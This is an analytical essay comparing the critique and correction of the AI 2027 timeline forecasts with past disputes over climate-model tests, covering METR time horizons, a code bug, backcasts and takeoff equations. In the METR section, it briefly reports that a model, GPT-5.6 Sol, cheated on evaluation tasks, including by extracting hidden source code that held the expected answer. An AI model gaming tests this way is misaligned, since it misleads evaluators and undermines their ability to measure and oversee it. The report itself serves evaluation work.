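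The simulation also turned out not to use the fit. The fit gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, but Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026. The forecasters said that the fit had informed these entries, and they reworded the write-up to make this clear. titotal had at first accused them of leaving the entries out of the write-up, but withdrew the accusation after finding them in a table. The forecasters later agreed that the RE-Bench step had served little purpose and dropped it from their next model.

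### The disputed graph

AI 2027 included a graph of past AI systems with a curve rising through them towards 2027. titotal found that the graph placed the newest system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30 minutes instead of 15, and omitted the two oldest, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%.

The forecasters explained that they had left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because such short horizons were meaningless. titotal asked why GPT-3's two-second horizon was meaningless if GPT-3.5's eight-second horizon was not. The forecasters later gave a better reason: METR had measured the oldest systems on a separate set of very short tasks. They admitted that this applied to some extent to GPT-3.5 as well. The difference in tasks is a good reason to give those points less weight, but the forecasters could have plotted them and explained the difference.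 A later version of the graph included them, and the curve fitted less well.

More seriously, the model had not produced the curve. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Yet Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, had called it the scenario's prediction, and both he and Kokotajlo had cited new OpenAI models landing near it as support, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to tell. titotal also measured the curve and found that it didn't match its caption. Going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, and from 16 to 30 about one year, a much bigger drop than the caption's 15%. The forecasters eventually found a bug that would explain this. Their code had made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon.

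Lifland compared the graph with real runs of the model and agreed that the graph was not representative. The forecasters apologised, corrected the position of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and published a revised graph with runs from the model. They still thought titotal overestimated the mistake. The drawn curve was higher during 2025 than a typical run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the new OpenAI results would have looked even better compared with that run. This is a fair defence against the suspicion that they chose the curve to flatter the forecast. But the forecasters had adjusted the curve when they added points, so a new result close to it was weak evidence for the model.

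### How far to trust METR's points

Each point on METR's graph is an estimate with a large error. METR (2026) analyzed where the errors come from and concluded that the choice of tasks matters most. The test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 groups, and none takes a human more than 30 hours. With a different selection of similar tasks, a model's horizon could easily be twice as long or half as long. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite, but just over seven hours when METR left out the 34 tasks whose text is public. A handful of RE-Bench tasks accounted for almost all of the difference. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of them.

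METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, and failures on easy tasks can lengthen the model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. With the real data, the curve has to slope gently to allow for a few failures on easy tasks, and the gentle slope makes the estimated horizon longer. METR had also mistakenly used a statistical correction that flattened the curves further. Removing it in March shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

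The human times are uncertain too. METR usually has about four people attempt a task, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so an expert's estimate is used instead. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length was overestimated, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might shorten those horizons by 30%, although METR could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%.

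Some of these errors affect a forecast more than others. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At one doubling every 131 days, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. An error that grows with task length would affect the forecast more because it would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR's public data cannot rule out one such error. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

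Version 1.1 of the test suite, which METR (2026) released in January, shows how the choice of tasks can change the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times. Having more long tasks reduced the uncertainty at the top, lowering the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

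Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from a change in the tasks. METR considers the new suite an improvement, so 131 days may well be the better figure. But it kept the old estimates for the years before 2023 and joined them to the new ones, so a forecaster looking for a bend in the full record has to account for the change in measurement.

By the middle of 2026, the leading models had become too capable for version 1.1 to measure well. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

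The revised suite of November 2026 covers longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and few of its tasks require judgement. The measure therefore still shows that AI is improving quickly at work whose results are easy to check. It is much less reliable for determining whether a particular model's horizon is 40 hours or 80, and a forecaster needs that number as a starting point.

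### Starting a trend in 1998

Climate contrarians also argued over which years to count. The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, released a lot of heat into the air. For more than a decade afterwards, contrarians drew temperature trends starting in that year and said that warming had paused or stopped. The Australian geologist Bob Carter made this argument in a British newspaper in 2006.

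To see how the method works, suppose the temperature rises by exactly 0.2 °C per decade, except for one year that is 0.3 °C hotter than the trend. The table gives the slope of the best-fit straight line through records that all end nine years after the hot year.

| First year of the record | Trend per decade |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the hot year | 0.20 °C |
| 5 years before the hot year | 0.18 °C |
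| The hot year | 0.04 °C |
| 1 year after the hot year | 0.20 °C |

Starting in the hot year removes four-fifths of the warming, and starting one year later restores all of it. Real temperatures behaved similarly. The 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a trend of 0.05 °C per decade for the 15 years from 1998, but 0.14 °C for the 15 years from 1996. Climate scientists reasonably studied why surface warming had been slower than expected in those years. The contrarian conclusion that warming had stopped depended on the start date, and longer records did not support it.

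The start year matters just as much on METR's graph. The doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and, METR found, 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the ten doublings that Jurkovic needed would take 5.4, 3.6 or 2.4 years. Here a late start favors the forecaster who expects fast progress, and the critic asks for the whole record. Presenting 89 days as the trend without mentioning the other two figures would be the closest equivalent to starting the temperature record in 1998. Lifland and Jurkovic instead cited both the long-run and the recent doubling time and chose a value between them, with a wide range.

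When a climate contrarian uses only a small part of a long record, anyone can answer by plotting the rest. titotal objects that the AI record is itself short, so that answer isn't available. The longest available AI record isn't clearly the best one either, because companies changed how they train their models during it and METR changed how it tests them. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the air, shows a physical quantity that instruments measure directly, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on the method.

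### Reporting a range of medians

In the online discussion of AI 2027, a commenter called Anthony proposed that forecasters should stop giving a single median when they have no grounds for one. If a forecaster choosing the median for some input can find no reason to prefer 40 or 50, Anthony would have them keep both numbers and everything in between. Running the model with all of these values produces a range of median dates.

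This is different from having wide error bars, because even a very wide spread of dates has a single median. It's also different from claiming to know nothing, because Anthony thought AI was progressing fast enough to make a median of 2060 unreasonable compared with 2030. The argument was that intuition is only as good as the feedback that trained it, and forecasters get very little feedback about events like this one. Another commenter objected that a range of probabilities is not a probability, and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unfamiliar questions. Anthony replied that success elsewhere doesn't show how precise anyone's intuitions about advanced AI can be.

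In the same 2013 report, the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for climate sensitivity but declined to name a best estimate because lines of evidence disagreed. A forecaster choosing between titotal's two fits is in a similar position, since the 11 points don't favour either one. AI 2027 partly matched the IPCC's approach by publishing each forecaster's results separately, but each forecaster still gave a single median.

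Lifland agreed that nobody could estimate the inputs precisely and expected much of the disagreement to persist, but he didn't think this made the forecasts less worth publishing. He thought their main value was in giving people a framework for thinking about timelines and in showing the forecasters' reasoning more openly than an argument without numbers would. Anthony answered that if the forecasters' beliefs were imprecise, an imprecise forecast would show them even more openly.

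## Testing models against the past

Forecasters can test a model before its predicted dates arrive by running it over past years, which they call a backcast and climate scientists call a hindcast. This is an easier test than scoring forecasts made in advance, and a good result is weak evidence, because models that fit the same past can predict very different futures. A bad result means something is wrong with the model, the historical record or the test. Lifland and Jurkovic published the AI 2027 timeline model without a backcast. When titotal made one, it gave odd results, which the forecasters eventually traced to a mistake in their code. In the best-known climate dispute of this kind, the most serious mistake was in the critics' test.

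### Research speed in 2022

The problem was in how the model adjusted for AI's help with research. The simulation measures progress in months of work at the 2024 pace and moves forward one day at a time. If AI is making research 10% faster, one day adds 1.1 days of progress. That progress makes AI slightly more useful, so the next day adds slightly more. The simulation stops when the total reaches the amount needed for a superhuman coder.

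In the code, AI's effect on algorithmic research grows by a constant percentage with each month of progress:

*V* = *m*₀ × (*m*₁ / *m*₀)^(*p*/*P*)

Here *V* is the speed of algorithmic research, *m*₀ is its value at the start, *m*₁ its value when the superhuman coder arrives, *p* is the progress made so far and *P* is the total progress needed. The code then averages *V* with 1, because the forecasters assumed that better algorithms would not make computing power grow faster.

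The equation also works for negative values of *p*, which represent dates before the forecast starts. titotal ran it backwards with Jurkovic's inputs and got a research speed of about 0.6 for 2022, compared with about 1.1 at the start. titotal put the increase at 66%, which implies that the unrounded 2022 speed was closer to 0.66. Jurkovic had estimated a gain of only 3% to 30%.

The forecasters had tried to build that estimate into the model by setting *m*₀ to about 1.1, near the middle of Jurkovic's range, and expected its output to match. But a speed of 1.1 represents a 10% gain only if the speed without AI is one, and the model's speed for 2022 was much lower. titotal calculated that the equation could match both years only if a superhuman coder made research just 1.17 times as fast, whereas Lifland's median estimate was 8.5. titotal concluded that the equation was bad.

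### The bug

Lifland's explanation was that he had meant the code to interpolate only the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus one, and then add the one back:

*V* = 1 + (*m*₀ − 1) × ((*m*₁ − 1) / (*m*₀ − 1))^(*p*/*P*)

With this formula, going from a 1% gain to a 2% gain takes as much progress as going from 100% to 200%, which Lifland thought was about right. The result also never falls below one, so AI can't slow research down in the model. The table compares the two formulas using Lifland's approximate values, with 60 months of progress needed in total.

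| Months of progress from the start | Published code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 15 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 45 | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 60 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The formulas agree at the start and at the end, so checking only those two values would not have revealed the error. In between, the published code gave AI far too much influence on research. This made progress look too slow in 2022 and too fast over the next few years. Fixing the error made Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder nine months later.

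Lifland conceded that the write-ups were too imprecise to prove what he had intended. His best evidence was that the original code stored each multiplier minus 1, which would have been a strange choice if he had meant to interpolate the full multiplier. He took responsibility for the bug and said he should have caught it.

To test the corrected formula, the forecasters collected six estimates of how much AI had sped up research in the past, before looking at the new backcast. The estimates agreed reasonably well with the backcast, which answers titotal's objection that the model contradicted the forecasters' own beliefs. But the estimates came from Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three junior researchers working with the AI Futures Project, so the agreement doesn't show that those beliefs are right, and nobody had good measurements to compare them with.

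The bug had also distorted the backcast of the time horizon. When the forecasters repeated titotal's exercise with the original code, they also found that the superexponential curve fitted the past poorly and the exponential fitted it moderately well. After they fixed the bug, the superexponential curve fitted well and the exponential missed the three earliest points. They attributed much of the good fit to luck, since they had not tested it before publishing, and added that a test would have led them to the bug.

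In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi praised titotal's work but thought it demanded too close a match with past data in several places. Discussing the 15-nanosecond test, thezvi argued that the model's assumptions about acceleration looked forward from 2025, so it would naturally break for much weaker AI. titotal held that 2025 is not a special date and that a simulation started in 2022 should give the same relative speeds. The bug supports titotal on this point, because it moved the forecast by nine months and was easiest to see in the backcast.

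### How far the corrections moved the date

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay people who found faults in its work, and gave titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each. The nine-month change comes from the one direct fix to a mistake that titotal had pointed out. The total change was larger because it includes Johnson's suggestions and a few of the forecasters' own improvements. In the simpler method, all the changes together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

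The median wait, counted from the model's publication in April 2025, went from 28 months to 55. That is a large correction for a forecast best known for its date. But it brought the method closer to Lifland's personal median of 2030, which he had set later than his models' because he expected the factors they left out to cause delays. A 30% chance within three years would also be alarming enough for most of the forecasters' purposes.

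The forecasters argued that corrections of this size are normal in a young field and can go in either direction. They cited Davidson's takeoff model, where correcting badly estimated inputs moves the median from around 2040 to around 2030. This example counters the suspicion that every mistake in these models favours early dates, but it does not support the models' precision. If correcting a few inputs can move a forecast by ten years, the difference between 2027 and 2029 deserves little weight.

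### The dispute over tropical temperatures

Climate scientists had already spent years on a similar mismatch in the air above the tropics. When moist air rises there, its water vapour condenses and releases heat. Warmer air carries more vapour, so any warming at the surface should get larger with height. Climate models have shown this pattern since the 1970s. But in 1990, Roy Spencer and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published the first satellite temperature record, which showed no warming above the surface layer between 1979 and 1988. *The vertical profile of recent tropical temperature trends* (Mitchell et al., 2020) describes the result as a great surprise.

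In December 2007, David Douglass, Christy, Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer published a statistical test of the mismatch. They compared the average tropical trend from 22 climate models with trends from satellites and weather balloons. They concluded that the difference was statistically significant and that the models' projections were unreliable. Singer went further and wrote that the result falsified the hypothesis of human greenhouse warming.

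A group of climate scientists responded the same month in RealClimate's *Tropical tropospheric trends* (2007). They recalled that Douglass, Singer and others had published similar claims in 2004, and that those papers had trusted the measurements too much and underestimated the uncertainty of short trends. The full reply came in October 2008, when Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*, examined the test itself. It divides the gap between models and observations by a measure of uncertainty:

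*d* = (average model trend − observed trend) / (*s*/√*N*)

Here *s* is the spread of the models' trends and *N* is the number of models. A result above about two counts as a significant disagreement. The quantity *s*/√*N* is the standard error of the mean, which indicates how precisely the models' average is known. It shrinks towards zero as *N* grows.

The real climate has followed only one sequence of El Niños and other natural swings, so its record is not an average. These swings can change a 20-year trend a great deal. Santer and colleagues illustrated this with five runs of one Japanese model. The runs had identical physics and greenhouse gases and differed only in their starting weather, but the warming between 1979 and 1999 ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 °C per decade.

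### Why the test rejects a perfect model

Suppose a climate model is perfect, so that its runs differ from reality only in the timing of natural swings. Greenhouse gases cause 0.20 °C of warming per decade, and natural swings typically move a single trend up or down by 0.10 °C. The real climate happens to warm by 0.12 °C per decade, which is slightly low but ordinary. If the model's runs average exactly 0.20 °C, the gap is 0.08 °C. The table shows the test's result for that gap as the number of runs grows. The last column gives the chance that the test rejects a perfect model when the real trend could be anything natural variability allows.

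| Runs averaged | Standard error of the mean | Test result *d* | Result with natural variability included | Chance of rejecting a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.050 °C | 1.6 | 0.7 | 37% |
| 19 | 0.023 °C | 3.5 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.010 °C | 8.0 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 °C | 25 | 0.8 | 95% |

As more runs are added, the gap stays the same but counts as stronger and stronger evidence against the model under this test. If σ is the standard deviation of a single trend due to natural variability, then even for a perfect model, the gap between the real trend and the average of *N* runs typically has a size of σ√(1 + 1/*N*). The test rejects the model when the gap is larger than 2σ/√*N*. A perfect model therefore passes only if the gap is within 2/√(*N* + 1) of its own standard deviation, a range that shrinks to zero as *N* grows.

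Santer and colleagues found the same thing by experiment. They generated artificial temperature records from a single random process, treated one as the observations and the rest as models, and repeated this a thousand times. A sound test at the 5% level should have rejected the match about 5% of the time. The Douglass test rejected it 65% of the time with 19 records and 84% with 100. After they added the uncertainty of the observed trend to the denominator, the rejection rate came within one or two percentage points of 5%.

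They then applied both versions to real satellite data for the lower atmosphere from 1979 to 1999. The 19 models had an average tropical trend of 0.215 °C per decade. UAH is the record from Spencer and Christy's university, and RSS is from Remote Sensing Systems, a California company.

| Satellite record | Observed trend per decade | Douglass test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAH | 0.060 °C | 7.2 | 1.1 |
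| RSS | 0.166 °C | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Most of the difference comes from the uncertainty of the observed trends, which is about 0.13 °C per decade. The uncertainty is that large because each month's temperature resembles the last, so the 252 months of data contain only about as much information as 16 independent readings.

Passing the corrected test is weak evidence for the models. The uncertainty was so large that an observed trend of zero would also have passed, with a gap of only about 1.5 standard errors. Santer and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test, on the difference between surface warming and warming higher in the atmosphere. El Niño affects both, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the natural noise. The models' average agreed with the observations for all four surface records with RSS data, but disagreed significantly for all four with UAH data, even under the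 corrected test.

The statistical claim by Douglass and colleagues was wrong, but part of the mismatch remained if the UAH record was accurate. Their choice of data had made the mismatch look larger. They had access to three versions of one balloon record but showed only the version with little warming. They also compared model trends ending in 1999 with observed trends ending in 2004.

### Correcting the satellite record

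Satellites measure microwaves from oxygen molecules, which get stronger as the air warms. Scientists convert these measurements into temperatures and join the records of successive satellites. They also have to correct for each satellite's sinking orbit, drift in the local time at which it passes overhead, and changes in its instruments. A small error in any of these corrections can be as large as the temperature trend.

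Spencer and Christy's record had errors of this kind. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that the satellites' sinking orbits had created a false cooling trend. Correcting for this changed the global trend for 1979 to 1995 from −0.05 to +0.07 °C per decade. In 2005 Wentz and Carl Mears found that the correction for drift in the time of day at which the satellites took measurements had the wrong sign in the tropics. Spencer and Christy accepted this, and their global trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade. A new version of their record in 2015 lowered the trend somewhat.

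The rival record, from RSS, changed too. RSS began letting its adjustment for differences between satellites vary with latitude, as Christy's group already did, and its tropical trend for 1979 to 1999 rose from 0.130 to 0.166 °C per decade. Newer balloon records also showed more warming than older ones.

Santer and colleagues said they could not settle which satellite record was right, but they gave several reasons to prefer RSS. It agreed better with two other groups' satellite records and with the newer balloon data. From month to month and year to year, the UAH record showed tropical warming growing with height, as theory predicts, but over decades it did not. If the UAH record is right, some unknown process must change how the tropical atmosphere works over longer periods.

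Comparing a model with the past also tests the historical record, which may contain errors. Researchers had to correct the satellite temperature record, and METR has had to correct its time horizons. The dispute over satellite temperatures was easier to resolve because several groups independently processed the same raw measurements. No second group produces a series comparable to METR's time horizons.

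### Christy's graphs and the newer models

Christy continued the argument with graphs. In the best known, which he showed to a committee of the US Congress in 2016, the average of 102 model runs climbed far above satellite and balloon temperatures for the middle of the atmosphere. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate modeller, objected that the graph hid the spread of the individual runs and the uncertainty of the measurements, and that lining up all the series at the beginning exaggerated the gap.

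The last objection is correct but limited. If models warm 0.1 °C per decade faster than observations for 36 years, two lines that start together end 0.36 °C apart. Aligning them on their averages over the whole period leaves a gap of 0.18 °C at each end, which looks much better, but the difference in slope is the same. When Schmidt plotted the trends themselves, with their uncertainties, the observations were still towards the low end of the model range.

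Later comparisons avoided the error in the 2007 test and found more warming in the models than in the observations. In *Pervasive Warming Bias in CMIP6 Tropospheric Layers*, McKitrick and Christy (2020) compared individual runs from 38 models of the newest generation, CMIP6, with satellites, balloons and reanalyses, which combine many kinds of measurement. From 1979 to 2014, all 38 models showed more warming than the observations in the lower and middle atmosphere, both in the tropics and globally, and most of the differences were significant.

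The figure of 38 out of 38 is much weaker evidence of a bias than 38 independent failures would be, because every run is compared with the same observed history. If natural swings happened to hold down warming in those years, all the models would be too high at once. If the 38 runs came from a perfect model, reality would be equivalent to a 39th run, with a one in 39 chance, or 2.6%, of being the coolest. That chance is low enough that the result is still real evidence of a bias.

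Mitchell and colleagues also found considerable warm biases in the CMIP6 models over the tropics, and linked them to excess warming at the surface. McKitrick (2020) pointed out that neither team had known about the other's work, and argued that the problem had got worse with each generation of models. The agreement between the teams makes it hard to dismiss the bias as an artefact of Christy's methods.

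McKitrick and Christy argued that models overstate tropical warming because their climate sensitivity is too high, and they repeated the claim with Spencer in a 2025 report for the US Energy Department. In 2021 Stephen Po-Chedley and colleagues found that 13% of CMIP6 runs matched the observed tropical trend. These runs had little warming in the central and eastern Pacific, as in reality, and came from models with both low and high sensitivity. So a model's sensitivity does not determine its tropical trend, and part of the gap between models and observations may come from natural variability in the Pacific.

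### Models that warm too fast

Mainstream climate scientists had found a related fault themselves. Hausfather and colleagues warned other researchers about what they called the "hot model" problem in *Climate simulations* (*Nature*, 2022), and gave the details in *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (Carbon Brief, 2022). Climate sensitivity is above 5 °C in 18% of the CMIP6 models, while a major review of the evidence in 2020 had put the likely range at 2.6 to 4.1 °C. The hottest models also reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that scientists tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it.

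These models raise the CMIP6 average, which, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, has warmed about 25% faster than the real climate over the past 55 years. In earlier reports the IPCC had mostly weighted every model equally, which worked tolerably well while the models' range matched the other evidence. For its 2021 report it weighted the models by how well they matched past warming, and combined the result with a simpler model set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. This lowered the projected warming between the late 2010s and 2100 by 15% to 29%, depending on the emissions scenario.

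The IPCC published its corrected projections only for global temperature and sea level. Researchers who study local droughts or heatwaves still had to use the raw models, and many kept averaging all of them. Hausfather and colleagues suggested a simple filter based on the transient climate response, which is how much a model warms by the time carbon dioxide, rising 1% a year, has doubled. Keeping only models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C reproduces the IPCC's global figures and discards 40% of the models. Filtering on climate sensitivity also works, but discards 60%.

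They also proposed a way to keep every model: researchers can look at each model's results when its simulated world has warmed by 2 °C, rather than in 2100. A hot model reaches 2 °C too early, but its rainfall or drought patterns at that temperature may still be useful. Researchers then have to estimate separately when the real world will reach 2 °C.

Hausfather and colleagues wanted to keep the hot models available, because they put the chance that sensitivity exceeds 5 °C at slightly more than 5%, and planners who worry about the worst cases need to know what such a world would look like. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, objected to playing down hot models even in ordinary studies of climate impacts. Filtering also makes the models harder to test, because once scientists have chosen models partly for matching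 past warming, the match no longer counts as independent evidence that the models are right.

### What checking changed

Checking changed the AI forecast more than the climate one. It nearly doubled the median wait for a superhuman coder in the AI 2027 model's simpler method. It cut the future warming in the raw CMIP6 average by 15% to 29%, which brought the projections back close to those of the previous generation of models. Dates and degrees are not directly comparable, but we would expect this difference because several kinds of evidence limit how much estimates of climate sensitivity can change, while the AI date depended mostly on a few judgements.

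In each case the critics also drew conclusions that went beyond the fault they had found. The bug in the AI 2027 code was real, but the corrected model still gave substantial odds of a superhuman coder within a few years. The tropical mismatch was partly real, but it could not have falsified greenhouse warming, as Singer claimed it did. Warming grows with height in the tropics whatever heats the surface, so a missing pattern would point to a problem with the measurements or the physics of moist air, not to the cause of the surface warming.

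Peer review did not catch the flaws in the test by Douglass and colleagues, and the correction took about ten months. titotal published the good test, a backcast, on a personal blog. The economist Tyler Cowen cited titotal's critique as proof that forecasts like AI 2027 need traditional peer review, and thezvi answered that the public exchange was the peer review. The exchange did find the bug, although the forecasters took about half a year to publish a full explanation.

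The error in the 2007 test has also been repeated. RealClimate (2022) reported that a new paper by Nicola Scafetta, which claimed to rule out many of the CMIP6 models, had ignored the uncertainty of the observations and used the models' averages instead of their individual runs. McKitrick and Christy had stopped relying on averages alone two years earlier, which makes their finding harder to dismiss.

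## Feedback loops: AI research automation and climate sensitivity

AI has never done most of AI research, so nobody can test a takeoff model against past data from the conditions it describes. The forecast comes from an assumed feedback loop between AI and the research that improves it. Climate models also contain feedback loops, and contrarians have argued for decades that these loops are much weaker than modellers think.

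### The equation behind a takeoff

Most takeoff models use a version of an equation that economists apply to research in general. Write *S* for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and *I* for research input, which covers the people, AI systems and computing power doing the research. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *I*^λ × *S*^(−β)

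Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the input to double its pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the pace halves each time the software becomes four times as efficient.

With a fixed group of human researchers, *I* stays the same while *S* rises, so growth slows. Companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Once AI does the research, *I* can rise along with *S*, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. If *I* rises in proportion to *S*, the two powers combine:

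growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(λ − β)

Growth now speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), which divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor. When λ − β is 0.15, the factor is 1.11 and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. This curve has the same shape as the superexponential curve in AI 2027 and also becomes infinite at a fixed date. Lifland and Jurkovic justified their curve by the nature of long tasks, whereas this one comes from AI improving itself.

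The table shows how much the difference between the exponents matters if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.26 | 20% longer | 26 years |
| 0 | the same time | 10 years |
| 0.15 | 10% less time | 6.5 years |
| 0.51 | 30% less time | 3.2 years |

The takeoff model published with AI 2027 resembled the last row of the table. The median of the December 2025 model that replaced it resembles the first row if only research taste improves. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the AI Futures Project's runs. These comparisons are loose because both models count doublings of the AI R&D speedup instead of software efficiency. Growing computing power and better coding also make the simulated takeoffs faster than taste alone would.

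### Measuring the exponents

Nobody has measured λ and β separately with much confidence, but past data can give their ratio. If software has improved at a steady rate, the boost from growing research input must have cancelled the drag from harder ideas. That means λ times the growth rate of *I* equals β times the growth rate of *S*, so

λ/β = growth rate of *S* / growth rate of *I*

Researchers often call this ratio *r*. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Estimates above one imply acceleration after full automation, although the data are limited and the models are simple.

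Whether growth accelerates depends on *r*, the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.65 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.3 and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.195 and β is 0.15, *r* is still 1.3, but each doubling takes only 3% less time. So even a precise value of *r* would leave the speed of a takeoff very uncertain.

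Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research input each triple every year, which makes the ratio one. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale, and found that each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15% to sustain an acceleration.

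Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

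The result depends heavily on the assumed tripling of algorithmic efficiency. The same paper lists several other estimates, and the table shows how the result changes when these replace the tripling and everything else stays the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value used) | 1.0 | 15% |
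| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (a newer estimate for all of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that AI is not yet accelerating in this way is therefore reasonable, but it depends on which estimate is used.

The objection that ideas get harder to find has already changed one model. The AI Futures Project found that it had unknowingly assumed in its AI 2027 timeline model that software progress never gets harder. In the model, an AI that made research twice as fast would have doubled the growth rate forever. Together, correcting this and lowering the estimate of how much early AI would help moved the forecast date about two years later.

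Improving only one part of the work can also have a limited effect on overall progress. Suppose two processes each account for half of the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total cost falls to 50.5% of what it was, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts that are easy to test and then stalls until it can improve the rest.

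### Computing power for experiments

The number of AI researchers can grow without any increase in the chips available to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments are this important, research input cannot simply rise in proportion to *S*.

Suppose that research input is labour to the power *a* times computing power to the power 1 − *a*. If computing power is fixed, *I* rises only as *S*^*a*, and research accelerates only if *a* × λ is larger than β. At Ho and Whitfill's low estimate of 1.2 for λ/β, *a* would have to be above 0.83. At their high estimate of 1.9, 0.53 would be enough. A modest role for computing power could therefore stop the acceleration at the low estimate but not at the high one.

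The bottleneck is more severe if labour and computing power are complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below one for complements and above one for substitutes. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited AI labour could at most double the research input if the elasticity is 0.5, or multiply it by 16 if the elasticity is 0.8.

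In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, which makes realistic experiments need more computing power, the two became complements. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

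*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is only about when AI thinking can replace human thinking, and states that its conditions do not cover shortages of computing power for training or experiments. The AI 2027 timeline model also left out experiments, and adding them to its successor moved the forecast date about a year later. The AI Futures Project replies that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments, a switch its model does not include.

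A related problem is that some new methods help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless once they get ahead of the available training compute. Software progress would then have looked independent of hardware even though it relied on ever larger training runs, and it would slow sharply when the runs stopped growing.

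### Data outside AI research

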